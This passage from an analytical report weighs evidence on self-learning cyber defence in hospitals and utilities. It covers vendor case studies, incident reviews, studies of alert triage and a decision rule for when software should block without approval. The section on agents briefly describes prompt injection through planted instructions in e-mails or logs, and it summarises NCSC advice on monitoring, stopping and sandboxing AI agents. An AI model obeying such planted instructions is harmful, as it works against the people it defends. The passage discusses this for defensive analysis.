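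Darktrace installed the Enterprise Immune System in September 2017 for a four-week free trial. Installation took an hour, according to the case study, because the system needed no tuning. During the trial, Darktrace staff wrote three reports that listed the anomalies and explained why each mattered. The hospital then signed a three-year contract, which also included Antigena for network traffic and e-mail.

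A trial like this can show that the product finds unusual activity and that staff understand its screens, but it is weak evidence of how well the product detects attacks. The case study mentions no staged attacks, and the supplier selected and interpreted the anomalies. The trial also lasted only four weeks, about as long as some guidance recommends for forming a first baseline, so the hospital largely judged a system that was still learning what normal activity looked like.

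Allocato and Knudsen conclude that the hospital succeeded in "significantly reducing the risk of cyberbreaches". They give no figures for attacks or false alarms before or after adoption, or for hours saved. Their two interviewees were Craig York, then the hospital's associate director of IT, and Darktrace's account director.

A later, undated customer story, Darktrace's *Milton Keynes University Hospital*, gives more detail on the software's authority to act. It describes autonomous response that works around the clock and can act without human intervention, including when the security team is out of the office. York, by then chief technology officer, calls the software "another pair of eyes, one that never sleeps" and values its ability to act within seconds. Darktrace also says the team no longer has "alert fatigue", the tendency to stop paying attention when there are too many alarms.

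York's testimony has some value as evidence, because he runs the hospital's technology and a small team has an obvious use for help at night. But the story includes no specific attack that the software stopped, and it is unclear whether the software was allowed to act on infusion pumps and patient monitors or only on office computers. The story also includes no count of blocks that staff later reversed, which could have easily supported Darktrace's claim that a response interrupts only the illegitimate activity.

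Contract renewals are somewhat better evidence than first purchases because the customer has used the product. Darktrace has announced that two unnamed NHS trusts, which have five hospitals between them, signed renewals worth a million dollars or more. Both used the Enterprise Immune System and Antigena, and presumably found them at least tolerable. However, a hospital that has not been attacked can't tell from using the software whether it would have worked in an attack, and a busy team may renew to avoid the work of replacing a security system.

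### Dordogne

The French case is more informative because it involves a specific attack and a change of setting during it. In a press release of 12 April 2022, Darktrace (2022) describes events in 2021 at the Dordogne hospital group, which had installed its detection, investigation and response products across eleven hospitals with nearly 5,000 staff. The products covered office computers and medical devices in the emergency departments.

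Two months later, attackers struck with Ryuk, a type of ransomware that can encrypt network drives as well as individual computers. According to Darktrace, events then ran as follows:

- a device downloaded some .dat files from an internet address that the network had not contacted before, and the software flagged the download at once
- Antigena was in approval mode at the time
- the attack began to spread quickly and threatened medical devices in the emergency departments
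- the team switched Antigena to active mode, which let it act without approval, and it stopped the attack

Vincent Genot, the group's head of information security, says in the release that ransomware could have brought the group's systems down in minutes and that detection alone is no longer enough. He clearly supports autonomous response, but the step-by-step account of the attack, including the statement that Antigena stopped it, is in Darktrace's words.

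ITPro's *Darktrace AI's Antigena helps stop ransomware attack at Dordogne GHT* repeats the details in Darktrace's release and quotes the same executive. It adds no interview and omits the change of mode, which is the most useful detail in the release. The article is therefore not a second source, though readers who found both might think a journalist had confirmed the release.

If the account is accurate, the software recognised the attack early. The claim that it stopped the attack is harder to assess. Staff who see ransomware spreading normally disconnect computers, disable accounts and shut down servers, and any of these measures might have halted Ryuk at about the same moment. Antivirus software may have blocked it on some machines. The attackers, who often control Ryuk manually, may have lost access or made a mistake. The release doesn't mention any of these possibilities, so it gives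 no reason to rule them out.

The attack was spreading before the team switched Antigena to active mode and stopped afterwards, but other measures may have contributed. The team made the switch at the height of the emergency, when it was probably doing everything else it could think of. To help separate the causes, a timed log would need to record when Antigena proposed each action, when staff approved it, which connections the software cut in active mode, what staff did by hand, and when the last file was encrypted. The hospital could also say whether the software cut off any healthy device after the switch, in departments where that might have affected patients.

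The baseline was also only two months old when the attack came, so it had had little time to absorb drift or slow poisoning. The Dordogne case is therefore at best evidence about young baselines.

### Which stories reach the public

A company's press office publishes successes, which would distort the record even if every story were true. Darktrace had more than 6,500 customers at the time of the NHS renewals. Suppose that 2% of them, or 130, suffered a serious ransomware attack in a given year, and that one attack in ten failed for reasons unrelated to the software. If the software raised an alarm each time but made no difference to the outcome, Darktrace would still have 13 customers a year at which an alarm was followed by the attack stopping. The percentages are invented, but the example shows why a handful of success stories is not enough to tell whether a product works.

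Failures are much less likely to be published. A hospital whose self-learning system missed an intruder has little reason to disclose it, since doing so would embarrass its managers, risk lawsuits from patients and show other criminals what software it runs. Minor failures, such as a block that interrupted a printer for an hour, are not interesting enough to publish. The failures that do become public tend to be disasters, such as the 2021 attack on the Irish health service and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, and the published investigations into them contain far more technical detail than any of the success stories above.

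The hospital cases show that named hospitals bought self-learning defence, that some kept it for years, and that at least one allowed it to act without approval. They also suggest that a team may begin by requiring human approval for the software's actions and give up that control under pressure. They are weak evidence that the software reduces harm.

### American utilities

Unlike hospitals, the energy sector has official programmes, but their published results are counts of participating companies. In April 2021, the US Department of Energy began a 100-day drive to improve the security of electric utilities' control systems. It encouraged utilities to voluntarily install technology for detecting and responding to threats on their operational technology (OT) networks in close to real time. By that summer, more than 150 utilities serving almost 90 million residential customers had installed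 such technology or agreed to, according to the White House.

The count of 150 utilities is substantial and is the closest available to an official adoption figure for electricity. It includes utilities that had only promised to start the work as well as those that had finished it. Utilities could also take part with products that relied on signatures or a fixed baseline, so the count covers monitoring in general, and an unknown number of the 150 use self-learning defence. Parts of the US grid have since been legally required to monitor some internal networks, so future counts will reflect compliance as much as voluntary adoption.

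Rural America gets much of its electricity from customer-owned cooperatives, many of which have few or no full-time security staff. Their national association, NRECA, developed a system called Essence with funding from the Department of Energy. Essence monitors a cooperative's network and flags anomalies soon after they occur, so a small utility doesn't have to rely on someone reading logs.

Essence shows that small operators can get anomaly detection without using a commercial vendor's self-learning product. However, its developer and funder both have good reason to describe it favourably, as Darktrace has with its own product. To assess Essence, an outsider would need to know how many false alarms a typical cooperative gets in a week, which intrusions the system has missed, and whether its baseline keeps changing after the initial learning period.

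### The attack on Polish energy sites

The Polish case is the most useful one from the energy sector because the account comes from the national incident-response team, CERT Polska, and includes failures. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They wanted to destroy data and equipment and asked for no ransom. CERT Polska published its technical report a month later.

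At the wind and solar farms, the attackers entered through internet-facing devices that served as firewalls and remote-access gateways. They then damaged the software of controllers and other equipment in the substations that connect the farms to the grid, in some cases by logging in with default passwords. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but continued to generate electricity. No security software prevented this damage.

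At the heat and power plant, the attackers tried to run a wiper, which is malware that permanently destroys files by overwriting them. The plant's endpoint detection and response (EDR) software blocked it, and customers kept their heating. EDR runs on individual computers and monitors what programs do. It usually relies on rules and models the supplier built from attacks elsewhere, and it can detect a program that overwrites thousands of files without any information about the plant.

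CERT Polska gives good evidence that automatic blocking can prevent serious damage at an energy company. It is not evidence for self-learning defence, because endpoint detection and response (EDR) software can block an attack without a baseline learned on site. People who cite the Polish case in favour of "AI defence" would need to show that the software had learned from the plant's own data and that this learning caused the block.

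The attackers had been inside the plant's network well before December, and had stolen information about its operations and obtained privileged accounts. The earlier defences had failed to remove them, but the final block succeeded. A self-learning system installed during that period might have detected the intruders' activity, or it might have learned to treat it as normal.

The plant, where security software worked, can't fairly be compared with the farms, where there was none to stop the damage, because the attackers used different methods on different equipment. EDR runs on ordinary computers and generally can't run on a substation controller. Software that monitored the farms' network traffic might have helped, because a new login followed by a change to a controller's software is rare there. But the attackers hit many sites within hours, so an alarm without a fast response might only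 have recorded the damage. Nobody has tested either possibility at those farms.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these cases includes a comparison between similar operators with and without self-learning defence. If hospitals with such a system lose fewer days to cyberattacks, the reason may be that they also have more money, newer computers and better backups, since a hospital that can afford one security product can often afford several. A useful study would match hospitals on these factors, or follow a group of hospitals that install the system in a random order and compare those that already have it with those still waiting.

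The surveys already compare organisations in this way on other practices. In the 2026 SANS survey, 46% of the organisations that test their recovery plans every year and fully include industrial systems in them expected to restore their most critical site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These figures are self-assessments, and organisations that test their plans this thoroughly are probably well run in other ways too, which could explain some of the gap. SANS could still ask whether respondents' AI defence tools keep learning and whether they have authority to block, and report the results in the same way.

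Days of disrupted care, or hours without control of a substation, would be fairer outcomes to compare than the number of attacks found. Better software detects more attacks, so the hospitals with the best software might appear to be the most heavily attacked. Researchers would have to include disruption caused by the software's own mistakes in those totals.

The study would also have to be fairly large. In the 2026 SANS survey, 34% of respondents reported an industrial incident within a year. Suppose the same share of operators without self-learning defence would suffer a disruptive incident in a year, and that the software halves this to 17%. Researchers would then need to follow about 100 operators with the software and 100 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. They would need many more if disruptive incidents were rarer or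 the benefit were smaller. The nine NHS organisations that had Darktrace in 2018 were too few for such a study, even with perfect records.

National incident reporting could supply much of the data at lower cost. A hospital or utility that reports a serious attack could also state whether it had a self-learning system, how long the system had been learning its baseline, whether it could act without approval, and whether it raised an alarm before anyone noticed the attack by other means. The authority would then receive reports of both failures and successes, including those that neither the supplier nor the customer would choose to publish.

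## Automatic action and human approval

The Dordogne hospitals let their software act without approval only when ransomware was already spreading. An operator deciding in advance whether to allow this has to weigh the risk that software acting alone may cut off healthy equipment against the risk that waiting for approval may delay the response too long. There is evidence of both, but most of it comes from antivirus programs and other tools that don't learn from the site, so it applies only indirectly to self-learning defence.

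### When protective software causes the outage

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent an update for Falcon, its software for protecting computers, to millions of Windows machines at once. A programming error in the update made the machines crash, and staff had to repair each one by hand because they could not install the fix over the internet. Falcon was not responding to a real or suspected attack, and the error did not come from a self-learning model.

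Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the outage's effect on US hospitals from outside their networks. They were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses for signs of ransomware. They sampled hospitals that keep their records in Epic's software and belong to an organisation with at least one public FHIR endpoint, a connection through which other programs can request health records. They probed the addresses in rounds of three hours and the record connections in rounds of two and a half hours, from two weeks before the outage to two weeks after it. They counted a hospital as disrupted if the number of responding addresses moved at least two standard deviations from its usual level, or if its record connection stopped responding.

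Of the 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) had a disruption. The address scans alone identified 460 of them, the record connections alone identified 206, and both methods identified 93. Record connections failed about 6 times a day in the two weeks before the outage and 128 times on the day itself, so coincidence can't explain most of those failures. The median failure lasted about five hours. The researchers investigated 1,098 disrupted services and classed 239 (22%) as patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans and for fetal monitoring. More than half were either irrelevant to care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify.

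These figures show whether systems responded to scans from the internet, so they don't measure harm to patients. A hospital could lose its outside connection while doctors inside could still read records, or lose hundreds of bedside computers with no change visible at its public internet addresses. The scans also don't show which security software a hospital runs, so the figures would include unrelated faults that night. The figure of 759 is therefore not a good estimate of how many hospitals used Falcon or of how many had care disrupted.

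A single fault could also spread widely in self-learning defence. Each site has its own baseline, so a bad one would normally disrupt only that site, but a bug in the vendor's code could reach every customer on the same day. Separate baselines can also fail together without a bug. Suppose a Windows update makes every computer contact a new address overnight. Detectors at hundreds of hospitals could all correctly flag this as unusual, and those allowed to isolate computers might do so. A vendor can release its own updates in stages but cannot control Microsoft's. Limiting how many devices the software can isolate in an hour would contain this kind of mistake, but not a crash like Falcon's.

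An older case is closer to a wrongful block. In April 2010, a McAfee antivirus update made the software mistake svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs, for a virus and quarantine it. Many computers crashed or kept restarting. Lifespan, a hospital group in Rhode Island, told reporters that it had postponed planned operations and was turning away emergency patients without traumatic injuries. The software did act on a false alarm in this case, but the alarm came from a faulty signature, not a learned baseline. Neither case shows how often a self-learning system blocks something wrongly. To find out, an operator would have to count the blocks its own staff reverse.

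### Six weeks of alerts in Ireland

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services, had the opposite problem. In 2021 it had 54 acute hospitals, more than 70,000 devices and only about 15 full-time cybersecurity staff. *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, describes how attackers spent eight weeks in the HSE's network before releasing the Conti ransomware. Several organisations on the shared national network received warnings.

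| Date in 2021 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | HSE antivirus software detected two tools popular with ransomware groups on the first infected computer | The software was in monitor mode, so it blocked nothing |
| 10 May | Antivirus software at "Hospital C" detected one of the same tools on two systems but failed to quarantine it | A security supplier told the hospital that the risk was low, and the hospital did not investigate |
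| 11–12 May | Antivirus software at "Hospital A" detected and deleted malware on several systems | The hospital hired investigators, reset 4,500 passwords and changed its firewall settings |
| 13 May | A supplier told the HSE about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, dating back to 7 May | The HSE's security team asked colleagues to restart servers |
| 13 May | A supplier warned the Department of Health of a possible attack | The department called in specialists, who installed endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on most of its systems |

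At about 1 a.m. on 14 May, the attackers ran the ransomware at the HSE and six hospitals, including Hospital C but not Hospital A. At the Department of Health, the new software blocked the ransomware on the vast majority of systems. The HSE switched off all its computer systems to contain the attack, and many clinicians went back to pen and paper. Recovery took more than four months, even though the attackers released a decryption key within a week.

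The first alert came 44 days before the ransomware ran, which was ample time for a person to respond, but nobody at the HSE had both the responsibility and the skills to follow an alert through to an investigation. Approval mode would not have helped much, because a request for approval would probably have gone unanswered too.

Automatic blocking might have helped, but the review doesn't show that it would have stopped the attack. On 31 March it could have stopped two tools on one computer. The attackers had installed a way back into that computer eight days earlier, and its antivirus signatures were more than a year out of date, so they might have returned with tools that the software didn't recognise. Little activity followed until 7 May. BLG (2022), a Canadian law firm, suggests that the original intruders may have sold their access to the Conti group.

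Hospital A's software deleted the malware, and the hospital still looked for the intruder behind it. Hospital C accepted an assurance that its software had dealt with the threat, but the quarantine had failed. An automatic block can therefore do harm even when it is correct, if staff assume it has ended the incident. This is a lesson from one case rather than a measured effect, because the hospitals may have differed in other ways and PwC did not independently verify the documents and interviews it relied on.

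People also misread the evidence. When Hospital A reported suspicious activity from two addresses that belonged to the HSE, the HSE investigated and wrongly concluded that the activity had started at Hospital A rather than on its own network. The next morning, staff disconnected the whole national health network, the most drastic block available. An early block on a few servers, even a mistaken one, would have caused far less disruption.

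### Why alarms go unanswered

Large organisations usually send alarms to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that checks each one and decides what to do. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 SOC workers and interviewed 21, from seven centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. Eighteen agreed that a person must take part in detecting a possible attack and in the initial analysis.

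The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's description of their own alarms, so it shouldn't be used as an average. Most of these alarms were what another interviewee called benign triggers: the tool correctly detected what it was designed to detect, but the activity had a legitimate explanation. One customer sold a type of drop-down table, and each sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. Each alarm wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but a tool allowed to block the activity would have blocked the sales.

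In another case, analysts noticed a huge amount of unfamiliar network traffic. The networking team, who sat next to them, could not identify it either. It came from a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling the analysts. A self-learning detector would probably flag the same traffic, and the people asked to approve its response would not know what the traffic was.

Alahmadi and colleagues also describe a 2013 attack on Target, the American retailer. A newly installed tool detected the malware that criminals were using to steal customers' card details. One team passed the alarm to another, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that function. According to the researchers, most SOCs get so many false alarms that they avoid automated decisions that could interrupt business.

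Approval can involve several organisations. An interviewee at a company that monitors other firms' networks said their team has no authority to shut anything down and can only notify the customer. A hospital that buys such a service in approval mode may need the supplier's analyst, its own IT staff and someone on the ward to respond before any action is taken.

None of the seven centres belonged to a hospital or energy company, and only two survey respondents reported using tools based on machine learning. In an earlier interview study, Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts don't regard false positives as a major problem. Some of the disagreement may come from how analysts define "false positive", since one who counts only alarms with no real event behind them will report far fewer than one who also counts alarms triggered by harmless events.

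Under ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's alarm-management standard for process plants, an average of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator is likely to be acceptable, and about two every ten minutes is the most an operator can manage. One every ten minutes is 144 a day. The earlier example of 5,000 devices with a false-positive rate of 0.1% produced ten false alarms a minute, which is 100 times as many. To get down to 144 a day, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.001%.

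Even that would be too many for one security analyst. A plant operator who gets a high-pressure alarm usually has instruments that confirm the problem and a written response to follow, but a security analyst must first find out whether there is a problem. If each investigation takes 20 minutes, the analyst can handle three alarms an hour, half the standard's acceptable rate for a plant operator.

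### How good the human check is

Approval mode depends on the approver being able to tell a real attack from a false alarm. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested this in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* by showing 12 employees of a working security operations centre (SOC) alarms from their own centre. The employees classified 83% correctly but could seldom give a correct justification. That accuracy is good for work that relies on experience, but the lack of correct justifications makes the decisions hard to audit. A hospital that records only "approved" or "rejected" can't later tell a sound judgement from a lucky one, and asking the analyst may not help.

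Several research groups have tried giving analysts an assistant built on a large language model. The model works with text, so it can read an alarm, decide which records to consult and draft a report. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in the SOC of a large university, where two of them worked as analysts. Their assistant looked up addresses, searched logs, identified the device's owner and drafted a report for the analyst to check. All its tools were read-only, so a mistaken investigation wasted time but could not change anything on the network.

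The researchers compared the assistant's drafts with the reports that analysts finally filed on 108 alarms.

| What the analyst kept | Alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 | 91% |
| The verdict (benign, uncertain or malicious) | 72 | 67% |
| The recommended action, or the recommendation to do nothing | 74 | 69% |

Analysts trusted the assistant more to collect evidence than to make decisions. They removed the recommended action from 34 reports, all of which came from the 70 alarms that the assistant had called uncertain or malicious. In two of the 34, somebody had already taken the action. If the assistant could have acted on its own recommendations, it would have taken up to 32 actions that an experienced analyst thought unnecessary.

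Many of the disagreements arose because the assistant lacked local knowledge. It labelled 40 alarms uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved one kind of connection that looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary at a university, where students run their own devices. The analysts knew how common it was, but the assistant had no tool to look that up. A self-learning baseline might do better here, because it learns how often ordinary behaviour occurs.

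There are also signs that analysts may rely too heavily on the assistant. They never went beyond its recommendations by adding or strengthening an action. Either it recommended everything necessary, or the analysts stopped looking for what it had missed. In 26 reports they deleted its statement of uncertainty, which made the findings look more certain in the permanent record than they had been during the investigation. The study can't show which verdicts were right, because the analysts read the drafts before deciding and no independent expert rechecked the alarms.

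Speed is the main benefit so far. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant saved the analysts who used it most 30% to 50% of the time per alarm, compared with those analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes. Three analysts handled 100 of the 108 alarms, and they chose which ones to give the assistant. Banstola and colleagues also summarise a study in which Kramer and colleagues tested language-model summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries the model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors, but those it wrote with analysts could save effort and read better.

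### A decision rule

An operator can turn the two kinds of harm into a rule for each type of equipment. Let p be the probability that an alarm is a real attack, C the cost of a wrongful block and L the loss that blocking a real attack prevents. If the software blocks, the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it does nothing, the expected loss is pL. Blocking is the better choice when pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

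p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose L is 100 in every case. For an office laptop with C = 1, the software should block when p exceeds 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%, so it can be reasonable to block the laptop even when the alarm is 99% likely to be false. For a gateway that carries readings from bedside monitors to the nurses' station, with C = 50, the software should block only when p exceeds 50 ÷ 150, or about 33%. These values are illustrative, and no hospital has measured them for this purpose.

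The rule compares blocking with doing nothing, but approval mode offers a third choice. Suppose that asking a person costs h in staff time, that the person always decides correctly, and that a share w of the loss occurs while the software waits for an answer. Asking then costs h + pwL. Blocking without asking is better than asking when

p > (C − h) ÷ (C + wL)

The table uses h = 0.1 and adds an invented substation link with C = 200.

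| Equipment | C | Block rather than do nothing | Block rather than ask, quick answer (w = 0.2) | Block rather than ask, slow answer (w = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | 1 | above 1% | above 4% | above 1% |
| Bedside-monitoring gateway | 50 | above 33% | above 71% | above 36% |
| Substation link | 200 | above 67% | above 91% | above 69% |

Waiting for a person is worthwhile if they answer quickly, especially when a wrongful block would do a lot of damage. If nobody answers until most of the loss has occurred, the thresholds fall almost to those of the simple rule. The same equipment could therefore reasonably have different settings at noon and at three in the morning. Human error also lowers the thresholds. If the reviewer misjudges one in six attacks and one in six false alarms, close to the error rate Moosmann and colleagues found, the gateway's threshold with a quick answer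 falls from 71% to about 55%.

### Why the numbers are hard to find

L is easy to overstate because most infected laptops don't lead to a major attack. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a viewpoint article on the CrowdStrike outage, gives an average of more than 24 days and $10 million for hospitals that have to fall back on downtime procedures after a successful attack. If one in a hundred infected laptops led to an attack on that scale, blocking one would prevent an expected loss of $100,000. If a wrongful block costs $100 in lost work, the threshold would then be about 0.1%. If only one in 10,000 did, the threshold would be about 9%.

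L also has to leave out any harm that the block itself causes. When software isolates a monitoring gateway, nurses lose the readings whether or not there is an attack. If the attack would cause 100 units of harm and isolation causes 50 either way, blocking reduces the harm by only 50, and the threshold rises from 33% to 50%. If isolation would cause more harm than the attack, the software should never isolate the equipment, however likely an attack is.

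C depends on how well staff can manage without the equipment. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* describes how clinicians have to record patient information on paper during downtime, which hospitals can practise in drills. A ward that has practised will suffer less from a wrongful block. C also grows with the number of simultaneous blocks. Isolating one laptop is a nuisance, but isolating every laptop in an emergency department would do far more harm than those nuisances added together, and a rule applied to each laptop separately would not account for this.

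The probability p is the hardest to estimate. It is the precision of alarms of that kind, which in the earlier example was 10% if every device suffered one attack a year and about 1 in 44,000 if only one device in 5,000 did. The first is well above the laptop's 1% threshold and the second is far below it, so two hospitals with the same detector but different attack rates could need opposite settings, and neither would know its true rate.

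A product may display "90% confidence" next to an alarm, but the number is useful in the rule only if about 90% of such alarms are attacks. Checking this requires a record of investigated alarms. A hospital that investigates 300 similar alarms and finds no attack can be 95% confident that p is below 1%, so it shouldn't let the software block laptops on that kind of alarm. For the gateway's 33% threshold, eight alarms without an attack would be enough to show that p is too low. Showing that p is above a threshold is harder because it takes real attacks, and most sites have few. Staged attacks can't replace them, because the testers decide how many there are and so influence the share of alarms that are attacks.

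With a self-learning defence, the record also goes out of date, because a score that meant a 5% chance of attack in March may mean something else in September. There is little evidence on how to present the probability to the person approving the action. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few experiments have tested how different displays of confidence affect analysts' decisions, particularly when one kind of error is much worse than the other.

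For most hospitals and utilities, the rule is probably more useful for ranking equipment than for calculating exact thresholds. An operator can be fairly sure that wrongly blocking an office laptop does less harm than wrongly blocking a monitoring gateway, even if it can't quantify the harm in either case. This supports introducing automatic blocking on office computers first and requiring approval for equipment that people depend on directly.

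### Britain's plan for a national cyber shield

The case for more automatic action is strongest when attacks are fast. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, plans a national defence system in which AI agents identify threats to essential services, including energy and healthcare. Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* reports that GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, wants to build such agents into "machine-speed cyber defence", partly because attackers have access to better AI. Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos can find thousands of unknown weaknesses in widely used software. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports rapid progress by AI agents in realistic attack scenarios and lists automated response among the ways defenders could use AI.

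Under the plan described by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's public-facing arm, "red" agents would look for weaknesses, and "blue" agents would detect and contain intrusions and repair faults. The NCSC envisages that the agents may not need human intervention, according to Computer Weekly. Futurescot lists six capabilities that the system requires, some of which need further research. One that the planners still list as something to develop is AI reliable and explainable enough for a system's owners to trust it to make safe changes in real time. A hospital would want evidence of this capability above all before handing over control.

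Another of the six is to block known malicious internet domains across the country. This is simpler automation, because it needs only a list of known threats, but a mistake in the list would affect everyone at once, as the CrowdStrike update did. The plan also calls for agents that cooperate nationally but remain under each organisation's control, so a hospital could keep stricter limits on its clinical network than on its offices.

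The NCSC's 2026 guidance on AI agents, which draws on a longer report with partner agencies in four other countries, covers agents in general, not only those used for defence. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the guidance advises organisations to start with small, tightly limited pilots and never to give an agent unrestricted access to critical systems. Before deployment, they should decide who monitors the agent and who can stop it. An agent whose actions the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain is "not ready for deployment". CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* summarises further NCSC advice from August 2026, which adds human oversight, logging and sandboxing (confining the agent to a restricted environment).

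This advice fits poorly with defence at machine speed. The NCSC warns that problems are harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review its actions, but acting faster than people is the reason for using one. Limiting in advance what an agent can do avoids some of this conflict. A utility could allow an agent to isolate office computers but give it no credentials for the substations, so nobody would have to catch a mistaken command to a breaker in time. The joint guidance on AI in operational technology, described earlier, also supports this approach.

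In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon argues that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. He quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker needs only a working method to disable a hospital's scanner, but a defender who wants to disconnect it also needs to know whether a patient is inside and who has the right to decide. A faster agent doesn't help answer either question unless the hospital has connected it to the scanner's schedule and agreed the rules with the radiologists beforehand.

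### Agents and anomaly detectors

The agents in these plans differ from the anomaly detectors used in most self-learning defence. An anomaly detector produces a score and, if it is allowed to act, usually chooses from a short list of preconfigured actions. A language-model agent reads text, plans steps and chooses tools for each one. Its model normally comes from a supplier and need not learn from the hospital's network, so the agent is not necessarily self-learning in the sense used here.

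Detectors and agents also fail in different ways. A detector's baseline can be wrong or out of date, whereas an agent can misread the evidence it is given. In one of Banstola and colleagues' cases, an alarm included a link to a known piece of malware as background information. The assistant reported the malware as though it were on the computer in question, although its own search had found no sign of it there. An attacker might also try to manipulate an agent by planting instructions in an e-mail or log entry it reads. Such instructions would have no effect on a detector that only counts connections.

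Operators therefore cannot infer from a detector's low false-alarm rate that an agent will choose the right response, or from an agent's well-written report that the detector behind it has a sound baseline. If a product uses a detector to raise the alarm and an agent to decide what to disconnect, p in the decision rule has to describe the final decision to block. An operator can estimate p only by recording what the combined system decided and whether it was right.

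## How operators can validate a defence that keeps changing

An acceptance test of a self-learning defence applies only to the baseline the software had on the day of the test. Operators can instead collect evidence in stages, give the software more authority as the evidence grows, and limit how far it may change before someone has to retest it. The main official advice on this is the voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) that CISA and eight partner agencies published in December 2025. Darktrace, Nozomi Networks, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco, Fortinet and BP contributed to it, so the advice on buying monitoring products comes partly from companies that sell them.

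### The claim and the alarm budget

Before testing, the operator has to decide on a claim that the test could disprove. A testable claim names the equipment, the types of attack, the time allowed and the number of false alarms allowed. A hospital could claim, for example, that "on our 1,200 office computers, the software flags at least 90% of attacks of six listed types within ten minutes, and the whole hospital gets no more than 20 false alarms a day." A claim like "the software detects threats to our network" can't fail a test, because almost any alarm would satisfy it.

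The agencies' own example has no alarm budget. In their fictional assessment, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and cut maintenance costs by 15%. The only requirements for false alarms are that they be "rare" and provide context. An operator that copied this wording for a security product would have no figure to hold the supplier to. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies do ask operators to learn how false positives compare with the base rate of true ones, which is Axelsson's argument, but they don't give an acceptable rate.

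CISA and its partners also ask operators to consider whether an established technology would meet the need. On a quiet substation link, a fixed rule such as "alert on any new device" may catch much of what a learned baseline would. The operator should test how many more attacks the self-learning system detects than the rule does, and how many more false alarms it raises.

### What a vendor can show

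A buyer can use vendor evidence to rule out a product with little effort. The buyer can ask whether the tested product kept learning, how many versions the vendor tried before publishing a result, and whether the detection rate counts whole attacks or individual points in time. Even if the answers are good, the buyer still needs to measure the false-positive rate on its own network.

The contract also determines which tests the operator can run later. The agencies advise buyers to negotiate terms that specify a product's AI features and where its models run, and to ask whether it works without a constant internet connection. They also want operators to be able to disable AI features, and vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A buyer of a self-learning defence should add the rights to save its baseline, pause its learning, load an older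 version and run a copy offline. Without these rights, the operator would depend on the vendor for most of the controls described below.

### Replaying the site's own records

The operator can next run the product on recordings from its own network, in chronological order. If the software learns from January and February, it should then process March one day at a time, updating as it would in use, and receive April's data only after it has finished March.

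A year's recording includes events that a short trial would probably miss, such as a ward opening or a winter storm. The operator can count the false alarms each event caused and try several learning speeds on the same data. If a ward opening was followed by a month of alarms, staff can find that out before they have to answer them.

The test is less useful for measuring detection, because most recordings contain few known attacks and may contain unknown ones. Recorded traffic also doesn't change in response to anything the software does. Some products accept only live traffic, and playing a recording at ten times its normal speed distorts the intervals between messages, which the detector may use. The agencies also warn against exposing production data in test environments. Hospital traffic can contain patient details, so the replay system needs the same protection as the live network.

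### How many test attacks are enough

The operator has to stage attacks to measure whether the detector flags them and how long it takes. Harmless ones might include logging in from an unfamiliar computer, copying dummy records to a hospital-owned server, or sending a command to a spare infusion pump. CISA and its partners recommend testing in stages, in which software copies of controllers can speed up tests that don't depend on physical effects, and later tests use real hardware.

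The test needs to reflect the live baseline, so testers should record the attack on spare equipment, insert it into a copy of the site's traffic and run that through a copy of the baseline. As with any attack added to a recording, the test can't show how the network would react.

If the true detection rate is d, the probability of catching n independent attacks in a row is dⁿ. A detector with a true rate of 95% has a 4.8% chance of catching 59 in a row, and one with a lower rate has a smaller chance. Catching all 59 therefore supports a rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. An operator that wants to allow for a miss or two needs to test with more attacks to support the same claim.

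| Detection rate supported at 95% confidence | Attacks needed, no misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The operator has to choose the number of attacks and permitted misses before testing starts. If a detector misses one of 59 attacks and the tester then adds 34 more to reach 93, the detector gets a second chance to pass and the stated confidence no longer holds. The 59-attack plan, which permits no misses, also rejects many good products. A detector that actually catches 98% of attacks has only a 30% chance of catching all 59, so a buyer who can run the 93- or 124-attack plan will wrongly reject fewer good detectors.

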